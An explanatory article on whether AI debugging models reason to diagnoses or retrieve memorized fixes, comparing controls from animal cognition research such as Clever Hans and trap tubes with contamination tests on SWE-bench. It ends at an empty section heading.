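# Distinguishing reasoning from retrieval when AI models debug and diagnose

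## What is the difference between reasoning to a diagnosis and retrieving one?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, following patterns learned from a very large body of earlier text. Programmers now use these models to find faults in software, engineers use them to work out why a running computer system has failed, and physicians use them to suggest what is wrong with a patient. In each case the model gives a diagnosis, which is a statement of what is causing the problem, usually with an explanation of how the evidence supports it.

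A model can reach a correct diagnosis by reasoning from the evidence of the case to the cause, or by retrieving an answer it has stored or looked up. Retrieved answers help only with faults that resemble recorded ones, so if a model succeeded by retrieval, its past success may not predict success on new cases. Its explanation may not be evidence about the case either, because a model can attach a plausible explanation to a remembered answer without using any details of the case.

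Software is the easiest place to study the question, since tests can check a repair automatically.

### How models learn to repair code

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token more likely next time. For a coding model, much of that text is public code. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists about 600 billion tokens of code organised by repository (a project's complete set of files).

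This material contains bugs together with their repairs. On GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, a user describes a problem in a post called an issue, and a developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The Qwen Team turned pull requests into exercises that contain the problem description, the code before the change, and the edit that fixed the problem. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pairing of issues and accepted fixes across hundreds of thousands of repositories.

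A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards results. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model works on a copy of a repository until it produces a patch (a set of edits to the code). It receives a reward only if the patched program passes the tests, so the reward is the same whether the model remembered the patch or worked it out.

Memorization is when a model stores particular training items that it can later reproduce or use. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. To limit contamination, the Qwen Team removed pull requests that overlapped with the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) it planned to score the model on. Its corpus of code and web text also has a training cutoff of 30 September 2025, which means it contains nothing from after that date.

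### What an agent does with a bug

An agent is a model that works in steps, reading files and running commands, until it submits an answer. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) divides a repair agent's job into understanding the report, localizing the fault, writing candidate patches and validating them with tests. Fault localization means finding the file, function or line that causes the failure.

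Finding the line where a program goes wrong is only part of a diagnosis. Smytzek and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the middle of three numbers. A standard statistical method, which looks for lines that run mostly in failing tests, ranks the line that returns *y* as the most suspicious. But a passing test runs that line too. The program goes wrong only when it reaches that line while *y* is smaller than *x*. A developer who knows the line but not this condition still has to find out why the program fails.

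In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) manually read 40 repair runs in which the agent had no outside help locating the fault. The agent usually started from a cue. In 30 runs it first searched for a name that appeared in the bug report or failing test, in seven it opened a file the report pointed to directly, and in three it guessed a class name from the name of a test. In 38 of the 40 runs it then looked further, at tests, callers or the code itself, and in 13 the evidence led it to change its first judgment about where the fault lay.

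### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known test of this skill, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

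For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human-written fix that comes with the problem (the reference fix, or gold patch) changes about 33 lines. The model does not receive this fix or the tests. The benchmark software applies the model's patch and runs the tests. A repair succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The pass rate is the share of problems the model repairs successfully.

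Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their issues were vague or their tests rejected valid repairs. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them and published a cleaned set of 500 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). In one of the 500, a function called `kernS` in an algebra library crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test uses that same input. Most of the tasks are similarly small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half come from the web framework Django.

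In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench. By February 2026 the top score on the Verified set was 80.9%, but some of that may come from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found signs of contamination in every leading model it tested. Pass rates can't distinguish reasoning from retrieval because they count every repair that works, however the model came up with it.

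### Five routes to one diagnosis

In an invented example, a calendar library has a buggy function that should return a day's number within its year, so that 1 January gives 1 and 1 February gives 32.

```python
def day_of_year(year, month, day):
    total = 0
    for m in range(1, month - 1):
        total += days_in_month(year, m)
    return total + day
```

A user reports that the function returns 32 for 1 March 2023 instead of 60. The fault is the `- 1` in the third line. Python's `range` already stops one short of its upper limit, so the extra subtraction makes the loop skip the last full month before the date. Deleting the `- 1` fixes the function. A model could reach this fix in at least five ways.

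One form of retrieval is verbatim recall. If the library is public, the complaint and the fix may both have been in the training data, and the model reproduces the corrected line as it might continue a famous poem. A model's storage capacity limits how often this can happen. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while a model of that size may train on roughly 7 terabytes of text. Verbatim recall is presumably more likely for bugs that appear in the data many times.

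The model may have seen the same bug in training even if it never saw this library. Another project may have had an `ordinal_date` function with the same mistake, and the model may be reusing that project's fix. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such near copies semantic duplicates. These are training items that share the logical core of a test item but are worded differently, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In Olmo 3's public training data, they found semantic duplicates for every problem in one set of short programming exercises and for 76% of the problems in a harder set drawn from programming contests. The share could well be lower for bugs in large repositories, which are more particular than textbook exercises.

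A surface cue can be enough to guess a diagnosis. When a function that loops over months returns too small a total, "the loop stops one step early" is a good guess even before reading the loop. Real bug reports often contain stronger cues. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) found that the text of 135 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues (27%) includes the path of the faulty file. Familiarity with a project can also help. For example, a model that has learned how Django arranges its files can often guess where a fault is. Liang and colleagues distinguish this familiarity from memory of a single task.

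An agent can also look the answer up while it works, even if the model has memorized nothing about the bug. For example, the project's change log may contain the line "fixed skipped month in day_of_year", or the same machine may have a newer copy of the library with the bug fixed.

Finally, the model can trace the code. With `month` equal to 3, the loop runs over `range(1, 2)`, which contains only 1. The total is January's 31 days, and adding the day of the month gives 32, the figure in the complaint. The correct answer is 28 higher, and February has 28 days in 2023. The loop never reached February, so its upper limit must be wrong.

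All five routes end in the same patch, which passes the same tests. The model could also give the same explanation for each, including an account of `range(1, 2)`, whether or not that explanation describes how it reached the answer.

### Telling the routes apart by altering the case

The definitions of retrieval and reasoning rest on how we would expect each to respond when someone changes the case. A model retrieves an answer when it produces it from a stored or looked-up item (the case itself, a near copy, or a familiar association) without working it out from the evidence at hand. A model reasons when it reaches an answer by steps that depend on the evidence of the case, so that the answer changes when the relevant evidence changes and stays the same when only irrelevant features change.

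A meaning-preserving edit to the calendar bug renames the function and its variables and rewrites the `for` loop as a `while` loop with the same fault. A meaning-changing edit corrects the loop but introduces a different fault, so that `days_in_month` returns 0 for February. The user's complaint stays word for word the same after this second edit, because 31 + 0 + 1 is still 32.

| Route | After renaming and rewriting | After moving the fault to February's length |
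|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | May fail, as the text no longer matches | Blames the loop |
| Recall of a near copy | Probably still correct | Blames the loop |
| Surface cue | Correct while the cue remains | Blames the loop |
| Lookup during the task | Correct if the search still finds the note | Blames the loop |
| Tracing the code | Correct | Blames February's length |

Renaming mostly detects verbatim recall. Moving the fault is harder to build into a test but more informative, because it separates tracing from every other way of reaching a diagnosis.

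Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, put the effect of small changes into a formula. They define a model's memorization advantage as

|p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

where x is an input from the training data, y is the output that belongs to it, x′ is a similar input that the model has not seen, and p is the probability that the model gives to y. They illustrate the idea with the model GPT-4o, which completed a Shakespeare poem well until slight corruption of the text made its performance collapse, while its performance on a recent BBC article fell off gradually. A steep drop has a second possible cause, as Djiré and colleagues point out: the model may simply lack the knowledge that the altered version requires.

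Reproducing an answer exactly does not prove that a model memorized it. A model that prints all 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have seen them in training or may have multiplied. Morris and colleagues therefore separate what a model retains about a specific dataset from what it has learned about the process that generated the data, and count only the first as unintended memorization.

Another approach is to use held-out tasks, which are created after a model's training cutoff or kept private so that the model cannot have trained on their solutions. Jimenez and colleagues noted that their method could continually supply such tasks from newly reported issues. A held-out task rules out verbatim recall of the fix, but the model could still rely on near copies, cues or lookup.

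### Why most diagnoses are mixtures

Retrieval and reasoning are the ends of a range. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work in which models memorize by piecing together several partly overlapping training sequences. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that, in models that had memorized noisy training examples, the circuits for general computation appeared to lie inside the circuits for memorized answers. If this holds widely, retrieval and reasoning can't be cleanly separated inside a model.

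Reasoning and retrieval can also mix within a single answer. Tracing the calendar bug requires recalling facts, such as the length of January and how `range` behaves. An agent may also suspect the loop out of habit, then run the function on a few dates and keep or drop the suspicion depending on the results. In that case, the first guess is retrieved, but the final diagnosis depends on the evidence.

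Skilled people often retrieve diagnoses too. An experienced physician may recognize shingles from the look and position of a rash before asking a question, and an experienced programmer who reads "one month short" checks the loop first. Retrieval is often the quickest sound method. When a popular library has a known bug, for example, an agent can save its user time by finding the fix in the change log. Retrieval is risky in cases like the zero for February, where a familiar complaint has a new cause and nobody checks the old answer before using it.

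## How do animal researchers rule out simpler explanations?

Animal researchers have worked on a version of this problem for more than a century. An animal that solves a puzzle may understand it, or it may have a habit that happens to work or be following a cue that nobody meant to give. Researchers in comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ across species, therefore try to design tests in which understanding would lead to one action and the habit or cue to another. In several of their best-known experiments, a simple control overturned what had looked like convincing evidence of understanding, though in a few the control itself turned out to be faulty.

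### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Morgan explained that the dog had lifted the latch by accident, got out, and eventually learned to repeat the movement. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches.

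In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan turned this caution into a rule that psychologists call Morgan's canon. Under this rule, we may never treat an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". For the dog, the higher faculty would be understanding how latches work, and the lower one would be learning by trial and error.

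Morgan added in later editions that the canon does not rule out explaining behavior by a higher process if we already have independent evidence that the animal is capable of that process. For example, if the dog had worked out several unfamiliar latches at first sight, an observer could reasonably credit it with understanding the gate as well.

Psychologists often mistake the canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, finds this mistake in works from 1899 to the 1990s. Morgan thought that it was often simpler to say that an animal had reasoned, just as it would be simpler to explain the Grand Canyon by a sudden crack in the ground than by the correct explanation, a river wearing away rock over ages. He based the canon on evolution. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so an animal may have developed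 only the lower ones, and a researcher needs good reasons for assuming more.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read words and name musical notes. He tapped out most of his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him the way one would teach a child and seems to have believed in the results. Hans also answered correctly when other people questioned him, which made a deliberate trick less likely.

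Visitors and journalists suggested that Hans was responding to tone of voice, smell, body heat, magnetism or even thought waves. All of these explanations require a person who knows the answer. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he therefore asked the horse the same kinds of question with a questioner who knew the answer and with one who did not. A horse that could calculate should do equally well in both cases.

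| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or unfamiliar surroundings could not explain the failures.

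He then tested how the answers reached the horse, starting with sight. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. An earlier attempt had used blinders that were too small, and in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans was right in 72% of those 39 trials, which von Osten counted as trials in which the horse could not see. On that count, Hans would have answered about half the questions correctly without seeing anyone, and sight would have looked unimportant.

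Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did this involuntarily, and people who watched Pfungst work with the horse missed the movement even when they looked closely. The movement might have accompanied correct answers without affecting the horse, so Pfungst manipulated it. He could make Hans fail by suppressing the movement and get any number of taps he wanted by making it deliberately.

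The wrong answers fit this explanation too. In one series whose individual answers Pfungst lists, Hans tapped 14 for an 8, 8 for a 4, 9 for a 7, 17 for a 10 and 9 for a 3. All of these errors are too high, as one would expect from a horse waiting for a signal to stop. When Pfungst asked him to spell three words using a table of letters, Hans got only *a* and *s* right, the only two letters whose places in the table Pfungst knew.

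### The trap tube

Hans needed a person to supply his answers. It is harder to show that an animal is following a learned rule about a piece of equipment, because there is no questioner from whom researchers can withhold the answer. The best-known attempt uses the trap tube, a clear horizontal tube with a piece of food inside. On one side of the food, the floor of the tube has a hole with a small container beneath it. The animal has a stick for pushing the food, which comes out if the animal pushes from the correct end and falls into the trap if it pushes from the other.

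In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli gave four monkeys 140 trials each. Three did no better than chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials, which looks like understanding.

Visalberghi and Limongelli then turned the tube upside down. The trap now sat above the food and couldn't catch it, so it no longer mattered which end Rb pushed from. Rb still avoided the trap. The researchers concluded that the monkey had learned a rule based on distance and was not considering what the trap would do to the food.

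The inverted trap became a common control, but *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) describes its weaknesses. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so even one that understands traps may keep avoiding it out of habit. Turning the tube over also changes how it looks, and the animal may treat it as a different problem. In *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics* (Silva, Page and Silva, 2005), adult humans given trap-tube problems also showed an unnecessary bias about where to insert the stick. Adults know that things fall into holes, so the same bias in a monkey is weak evidence that the monkey doesn't know this.

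Later experiments tried to test whether animals were responding to how a task looked or how it worked. Amanda Seed and colleagues, whose work Martin-Ordas and Call review, gave rooks a tube with two traps on its underside, one working and one harmless. Seven rooks solved two versions of the task. They could have succeeded by avoiding some visible feature, such as a black disk, so the researchers changed how the task looked but kept its causes and effects the same. Only one of the seven did well on the changed task.

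Martin-Ordas and Call made the opposite change. They took eight apes that had mastered a trap tube and gave them a tube that looked the same, with the same box underneath, but had no hole leading into the box. Before the test, the apes could pull food out of this tube with their fingers and find out that nothing fell. In the test, four of the eight responded to whether there was a hole. The meaning-changing edit to the calendar bug works in much the same way.

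### Epstein's pigeons

A solution can also look more original than it is. In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described chimpanzees that moved a box under a hanging banana and climbed on it to reach the fruit, sometimes after a pause that looked like thought. He attributed such solutions to insight. Robert Epstein and colleagues later got pigeons to do much the same (*"Insight" in the Pigeon*, 1984).

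Researchers trained pigeons to push a small box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a toy banana. They never trained the pigeons to push the box to the banana. When the banana hung out of reach and the box stood somewhere else, the pigeons looked back and forth between the two, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons without the relevant training did not solve the problem.

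The birds' training suggests a simpler explanation than insight, in which the situation prompted one familiar act and then the other. It is debatable whether this rules out reasoning, since nobody had taught the birds to combine the two acts, and people also solve new problems by combining things they know. But a researcher who saw only the test could not have known how much of the solution was old, and might well have called it insight. A model that repairs an unfamiliar bug may likewise be combining two repairs that were common in its training data.

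### Designing a test that separates the explanations

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that researchers must determine what an animal would have done if specific circumstances had been different in order to identify the mental states behind its action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites this as a reason for laboratory experiments. The definition of reasoning for models also depends on what the model would have done if specific circumstances had been different.

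To design such a test, a researcher lists the ways the animal could have succeeded and looks for a case where they would lead to different behaviour. The researcher should write down these predictions before the experiment, because an explanation that can fit every possible result gains no support from any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the concern that a critic can always find an associative explanation afterwards, one that relies only on learned links between cues, actions and rewards.

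Blinding has to cover everyone who might give the answer away. Hans once got 4 of 14 calendar questions right although his questioner did not know the answers. Pfungst noticed that the horse's keeper was present and knew the weekdays for those four dates. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, the keeper no longer knew the answers and Hans failed.

Researchers focus on the first trial of a new problem because the animal has had no chance to learn that problem yet. Thomas explains this with the oddity task, in which an animal gets a reward for choosing the object that differs from the others. After many such problems, a rat may have formed the concept of an odd one out, or it may just have become very quick to learn which object brings the reward. Quick learning helps only from the second trial onwards. Thomas and a colleague tested rats this way and concluded that they had good evidence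 for quick learning but not for the concept.

Martin-Ordas and Call also looked at first trials when they tested 31 apes on a problem that needed no tools. One of two upside-down cups had food under it. An experimenter moved one cup across a hole and nothing fell out, so the food had to be under the other cup. The apes chose correctly more often than chance, including on the first trial. They did no better than chance in control conditions, where the hole gave them no such information.

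Testing animals on new problems does not rule out every simpler explanation, though. Povinelli and Henley (2020) object that a task must be similar enough to past ones for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough to require reasoning, and that researchers have no principled way to find that balance. New bugs pose the same difficulty when testing AI models, because every bug has something in common with earlier ones.

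An animal's errors can help reveal how it solves problems, because many mental processes could produce a correct answer but few would produce the same mistakes. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend "signature testing", in which researchers study the whole pattern of an animal's errors, limits and biases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, if a debugging model gives a wrong diagnosis that exactly matches the published fix for a similar bug, retrieval is a much better explanation than faulty reasoning.

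### The case against the canon

Morgan's canon favors the explanation that appeals to lower mental processes, before any evidence comes in. Fitzpatrick argues in *Against Morgan's Canon* that this explanation should not be favored in advance.

Part of the problem is that "higher" and "lower" have no settled meaning. Some psychologists have used "lower" for processes that involve no thought, and others for less sophisticated thought. Thomas is more sympathetic to Morgan but points out that psychologists have never agreed on a ranking of mental processes. He thinks nobody can apply the canon strictly until they do, but that its spirit remains essential.

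Appealing to simplicity does not help much, because an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. If chimpanzees and humans behave alike, one sophisticated ability that both inherited may require fewer evolutionary changes than a separate mechanism in each. Explaining the behavior by basic learning may also require more assumptions about what the animal has experienced. Similarly, the modest-sounding explanation that a model has seen a bug before is a factual claim about its training data, and it can be wrong.

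Fitzpatrick also objects that a lack of evidence for a higher process is not evidence for a lower one. If both explanations fit the results, a researcher can leave the question open. A weaker version of the canon allows this, since it asks researchers only to withhold the higher explanation until they have eliminated the lower ones. Fitzpatrick rejects that version too, because it demands extra care only with higher explanations. Psychologists once assumed, with little direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing, during which a sceptic could have said that the bees were just following a scent. Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with "Evidentialism", under which researchers endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, regardless of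 which is more sophisticated.

Defenders of the canon reply that people need a push towards the lower explanation because they see minds so readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1944 experiment in which almost everyone who watched a film of moving shapes talked about the shapes in human terms, as chasing or fighting each other. The temptation to see a mind is presumably greater with a program that writes fluent explanations of its own answers.

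A more limited use of the canon avoids most of Fitzpatrick's objections. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ruling out a lower process first makes sense when researchers already know that the species has it. We already know that language models memorize, so anyone who wants to show that a model reasoned should test for retrieval. If nobody has run that test, we do not know whether the model reasoned or retrieved its answer.

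### Missing an ability that is there

Researchers have also reached wrong conclusions by being too cautious. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe an example with dogs. Researchers put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did not reliably find the reward, and early studies concluded that they could not keep track of an object out of sight. Later research found that the container distracted the dogs, and they tracked it instead of the reward. Several other tests now suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

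The details of a task can greatly affect how well animals perform. In one version of the trap problem that Martin-Ordas and Call discuss, the experimenters positioned two rakes, and the animal had to pull the one that would not drag the food into a hole. Fewer than 10% of chimpanzees learned to do this within 20 trials. When apes could choose where to put the rake, 74% succeeded within 10 trials. Both versions carried the same risk of losing food in the hole, so the low success rate in the first probably had more to do with the rakes than with what the apes knew about holes.

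### Applying the method to AI

Voudouris and colleagues propose that AI researchers adopt the methods of comparative psychology and guard against both kinds of error. Their example of too much credit is image recognition. Some systems name the objects in photographs as accurately as people do, but their accuracy collapses when someone alters the images in ways people cannot see. The systems relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

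Their example of too little credit is concluding that language models cannot add because they have made surprising mistakes when adding large numbers. A model receives text as tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token while a longer number is split into several uneven pieces. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, searched for unintended cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained simple statistical programs on features such as counts of words and word pairs. These programs could not do the reasoning that the questions were supposed to require, but on several benchmarks they still predicted the correct answers better than chance. Some language models also did better on the questions that these programs got right, but the pattern was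 not consistent, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They had found cues comparable to the head movements that Hans followed, but had not established that the language models used them. Testing that would require removing or reversing a cue and seeing whether the models' answers changed.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, are more concerned about models that fail a test despite having the ability it measures. They observe that researchers often ask whether a model succeeded for the wrong reasons but seldom ask the same about its failures. They call the assumption that failure always means a missing ability *auxiliary oversight*. Something else may have caused the failure, as when a nervous student fails an exam despite knowing the material.

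One of their cases is directly relevant to tests that alter code. Language models had done well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Other researchers then used a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and the researchers took this as evidence that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Critics replied that the shuffled version also required the models to count positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which they did badly without a tool. The change was meant to remove familiarity, but it also made the problem harder in another way.

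Altered code can have the same flaw, since replacing every variable name with random letters also makes the code harder to read. One way to check for this is to make the same edits to code the model cannot have seen. If performance falls just as far on that code, memorization does not explain the drop.

Memorization can hide an ability to reason. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks had already formed a general method for solving the problem while memorized answers were still interfering with their performance on new examples. A model that fails on an unfamiliar bug might therefore have some of the ability the test was meant to detect.

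This argument needs limits. Otherwise, researchers could use it to excuse any failure, just as they can use associative explanations to dismiss any success. Anyone who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor should name it and test whether removing it improves performance. Andrew Lampinen did this after an earlier study reported that people beat language models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

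Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's method because people would use a different one. A general procedure for adding counts as an ability to add even if no human has ever used it, whereas a table of memorized sums does not, because it is useless for any sum not in the table. By the same standard, a model could diagnose a fault through steps no programmer would take and still be reasoning, as long as the diagnosis depends on the evidence.

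### How models differ from animals as subjects

Epstein knew what he had taught his pigeons, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most leading language models were trained on, because the data are vast and largely undisclosed. Researchers can search the training data of a few open models, such as Olmo 3, but usually have to infer what the others were trained on. Unlike rooks, a model may even have been trained on the test itself and on published discussions of how to solve it.

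Morgan's evolutionary argument does not apply to language models either, because they did not descend from simpler animals. We therefore have no reason to expect their abilities to appear in the order in which animals acquired them. A model may complete a difficult proof and still fail a task that any child could do. Evidence that a model has one sophisticated ability is thus weaker evidence that it has others than it would be for an animal.

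In other respects, models are much easier to test. An ape may learn something from every trial, so it has only one first trial on each problem. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, and a researcher can restart it with no record of the previous attempt, so every run can be a first trial. The researcher can also give the original bug to one copy of a model and the altered bug to an identical copy, whereas the eight apes in the fake-trap experiment differed in species, age and experience. This advantage lasts only while the test stays private, since a later model may train on a published version.

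Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Millière and Rathkopf consider this the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure, but they caution that a circuit that looks meaningful may contribute little to what the model does.

Most of the animal controls have a practical counterpart for models that debug code:

| Animal control | Simpler explanation under test | Counterpart for debugging models |
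|---|---|---|
| Known training history (Epstein's pigeons) | The animal is repeating or joining familiar acts | Search the training data for the bug and near copies, or use a held-out task |
| Questioner who does not know the answer (Clever Hans) | A person is giving cues | Remove file paths and guesses about the cause from the bug report |
| Large blinders (Clever Hans) | The answer arrives during the trial | Block web access, change logs and newer copies of the code |
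| First trial of a new problem (cups and hole) | The animal learns the answer during testing | Start a fresh run on a held-out task and count only the first diagnosis |
| New appearance, same function (rooks) | A habit depends on how the problem looks | Make a meaning-preserving change, such as renaming variables |
| Same appearance, new function (fake trap) | A habit ignores what causes the outcome | Make a meaning-changing edit, such as moving the fault |
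| Pattern of errors (Hans's extra taps) | A cue or stored answer produces the response | Check whether wrong diagnoses match the fix for the original bug |

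## How can we tell whether a model has already seen the bug?

Most companies do not disclose their training data, so researchers have to infer whether a model has seen a particular bug. They can do this from what the model writes, the probabilities it assigns to pieces of code, or the history of the code. A model that saw a fix in training may not have stored it, or may have stored it without using it to solve the bug. Most methods can show that a model saw or stored a fix, but very few can show that it used one.

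### Withholding the evidence

If a model gives the right answer without the information needed to work it out, it is probably relying on memorized information. Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing, without showing them the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 still named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

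Some of those answers could be guesses, since many issues mention the file and large projects tend to name files predictably. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on other sets of tasks. They also recalculated the scores without the issues that contain a file path or an import statement, a line of code that often gives the path away. Their chart shows these results for o3:

| Source of the tasks | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
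|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |
| RefactorBench (requests to reorganize code) | 43% | 42% |
| C# projects | 30% | 18% |

The paper's text gives different ranges from the chart for some groups, including a maximum of 53% for the other popular projects, but the overall pattern is the same. Copying a path out of the issue explains little of o3's success on SWE-bench Verified, because its score falls by only six points when issues that contain the path are excluded. The last two rows are weak comparisons because RefactorBench requests average 15 tokens, against 451 for a Verified issue, and the C# tasks use a different programming language.

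### Separating a remembered bug from a familiar project

A model could do well on this test by remembering the particular bug, which Liang and colleagues call instance-specific memorization, or by knowing the project, which they call repository-bias memorization. They consider the second effect more dramatic.

The paper's chart suggests memory of particular bugs more than familiarity with the projects. The ten models average 67% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, but only 50% on newer issues from the same 12 projects and 50% on issues from the other popular projects. If familiarity with the 12 projects explained most of the higher score, the models should have done better on new issues from those projects than on issues from elsewhere.

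The drop could have other causes. Developers chose the Verified tasks partly because their issues were clear, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. Files may also have moved since the models' training. But clarity can't fully explain the drop, because the models averaged about 64% on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set.

Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. The models received the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, but no description of their inputs. The researchers then measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the real, repaired function. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects. Two programmers writing the same function will share some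 short sequences, so the difference between the groups is more informative than any one figure.

Comparing a model's output with both the buggy and the repaired function also helps to separate memory of the fix from memory of the project. A model that has seen the fix should produce code closer to the repaired function, while one that knows only the old code should produce something closer to the buggy one. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the repaired version by a few percentage points. On newer issues, most of the models tested produced code closer to the buggy version.

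In a test called prefix completion, the models saw the lines just before the code that the fix had changed, but not the issue, and continued from there. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These figures are hard to interpret because a changed passage may be only one line long, which a capable model could guess. Liang and colleagues did not report the same test on newer tasks, which would help show how often models guess correctly.

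Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, reported a much larger gap. They gave Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 only the issue text and checked whether the models named every file that the fix changed. Claude 3.5 did so for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 12.2% of tasks from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects. Prathifkumar and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had seen the Verified tasks before.

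Much of that gap may come from the size of the fixes. When one correct file was enough, Claude 3.5 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on BeetleBox. The BeetleBox score more than tripled under this easier rule, which suggests that many BeetleBox fixes involve several files. Prathifkumar and colleagues also repeated the test after giving the model a list of the project's files. Claude 3.5 then named at least one correct file in 83.6% of the Verified tasks and 87.2% of the January 2025 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. On this measure, the model did no better on the tasks it supposedly remembered.

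Withholding evidence works best when the answer is almost impossible to guess. *Reveree* (2026) uses security puzzles in which the solver must analyse a program to recover a secret string, called a flag. Given only each puzzle's description, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for 7.4% of the puzzles from picoCTF, a public competition, a result that is hard to explain without memory.

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a similarly strict test to filter a set of 1,531 repair tasks. The researchers asked a model to produce each patch without a description of the issue, and removed the 128 tasks on which it succeeded. A test this strict should produce few false alarms, but it will miss any memorized fix that the model reproduces only when given a cue.

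### Asking the model to recite the fix

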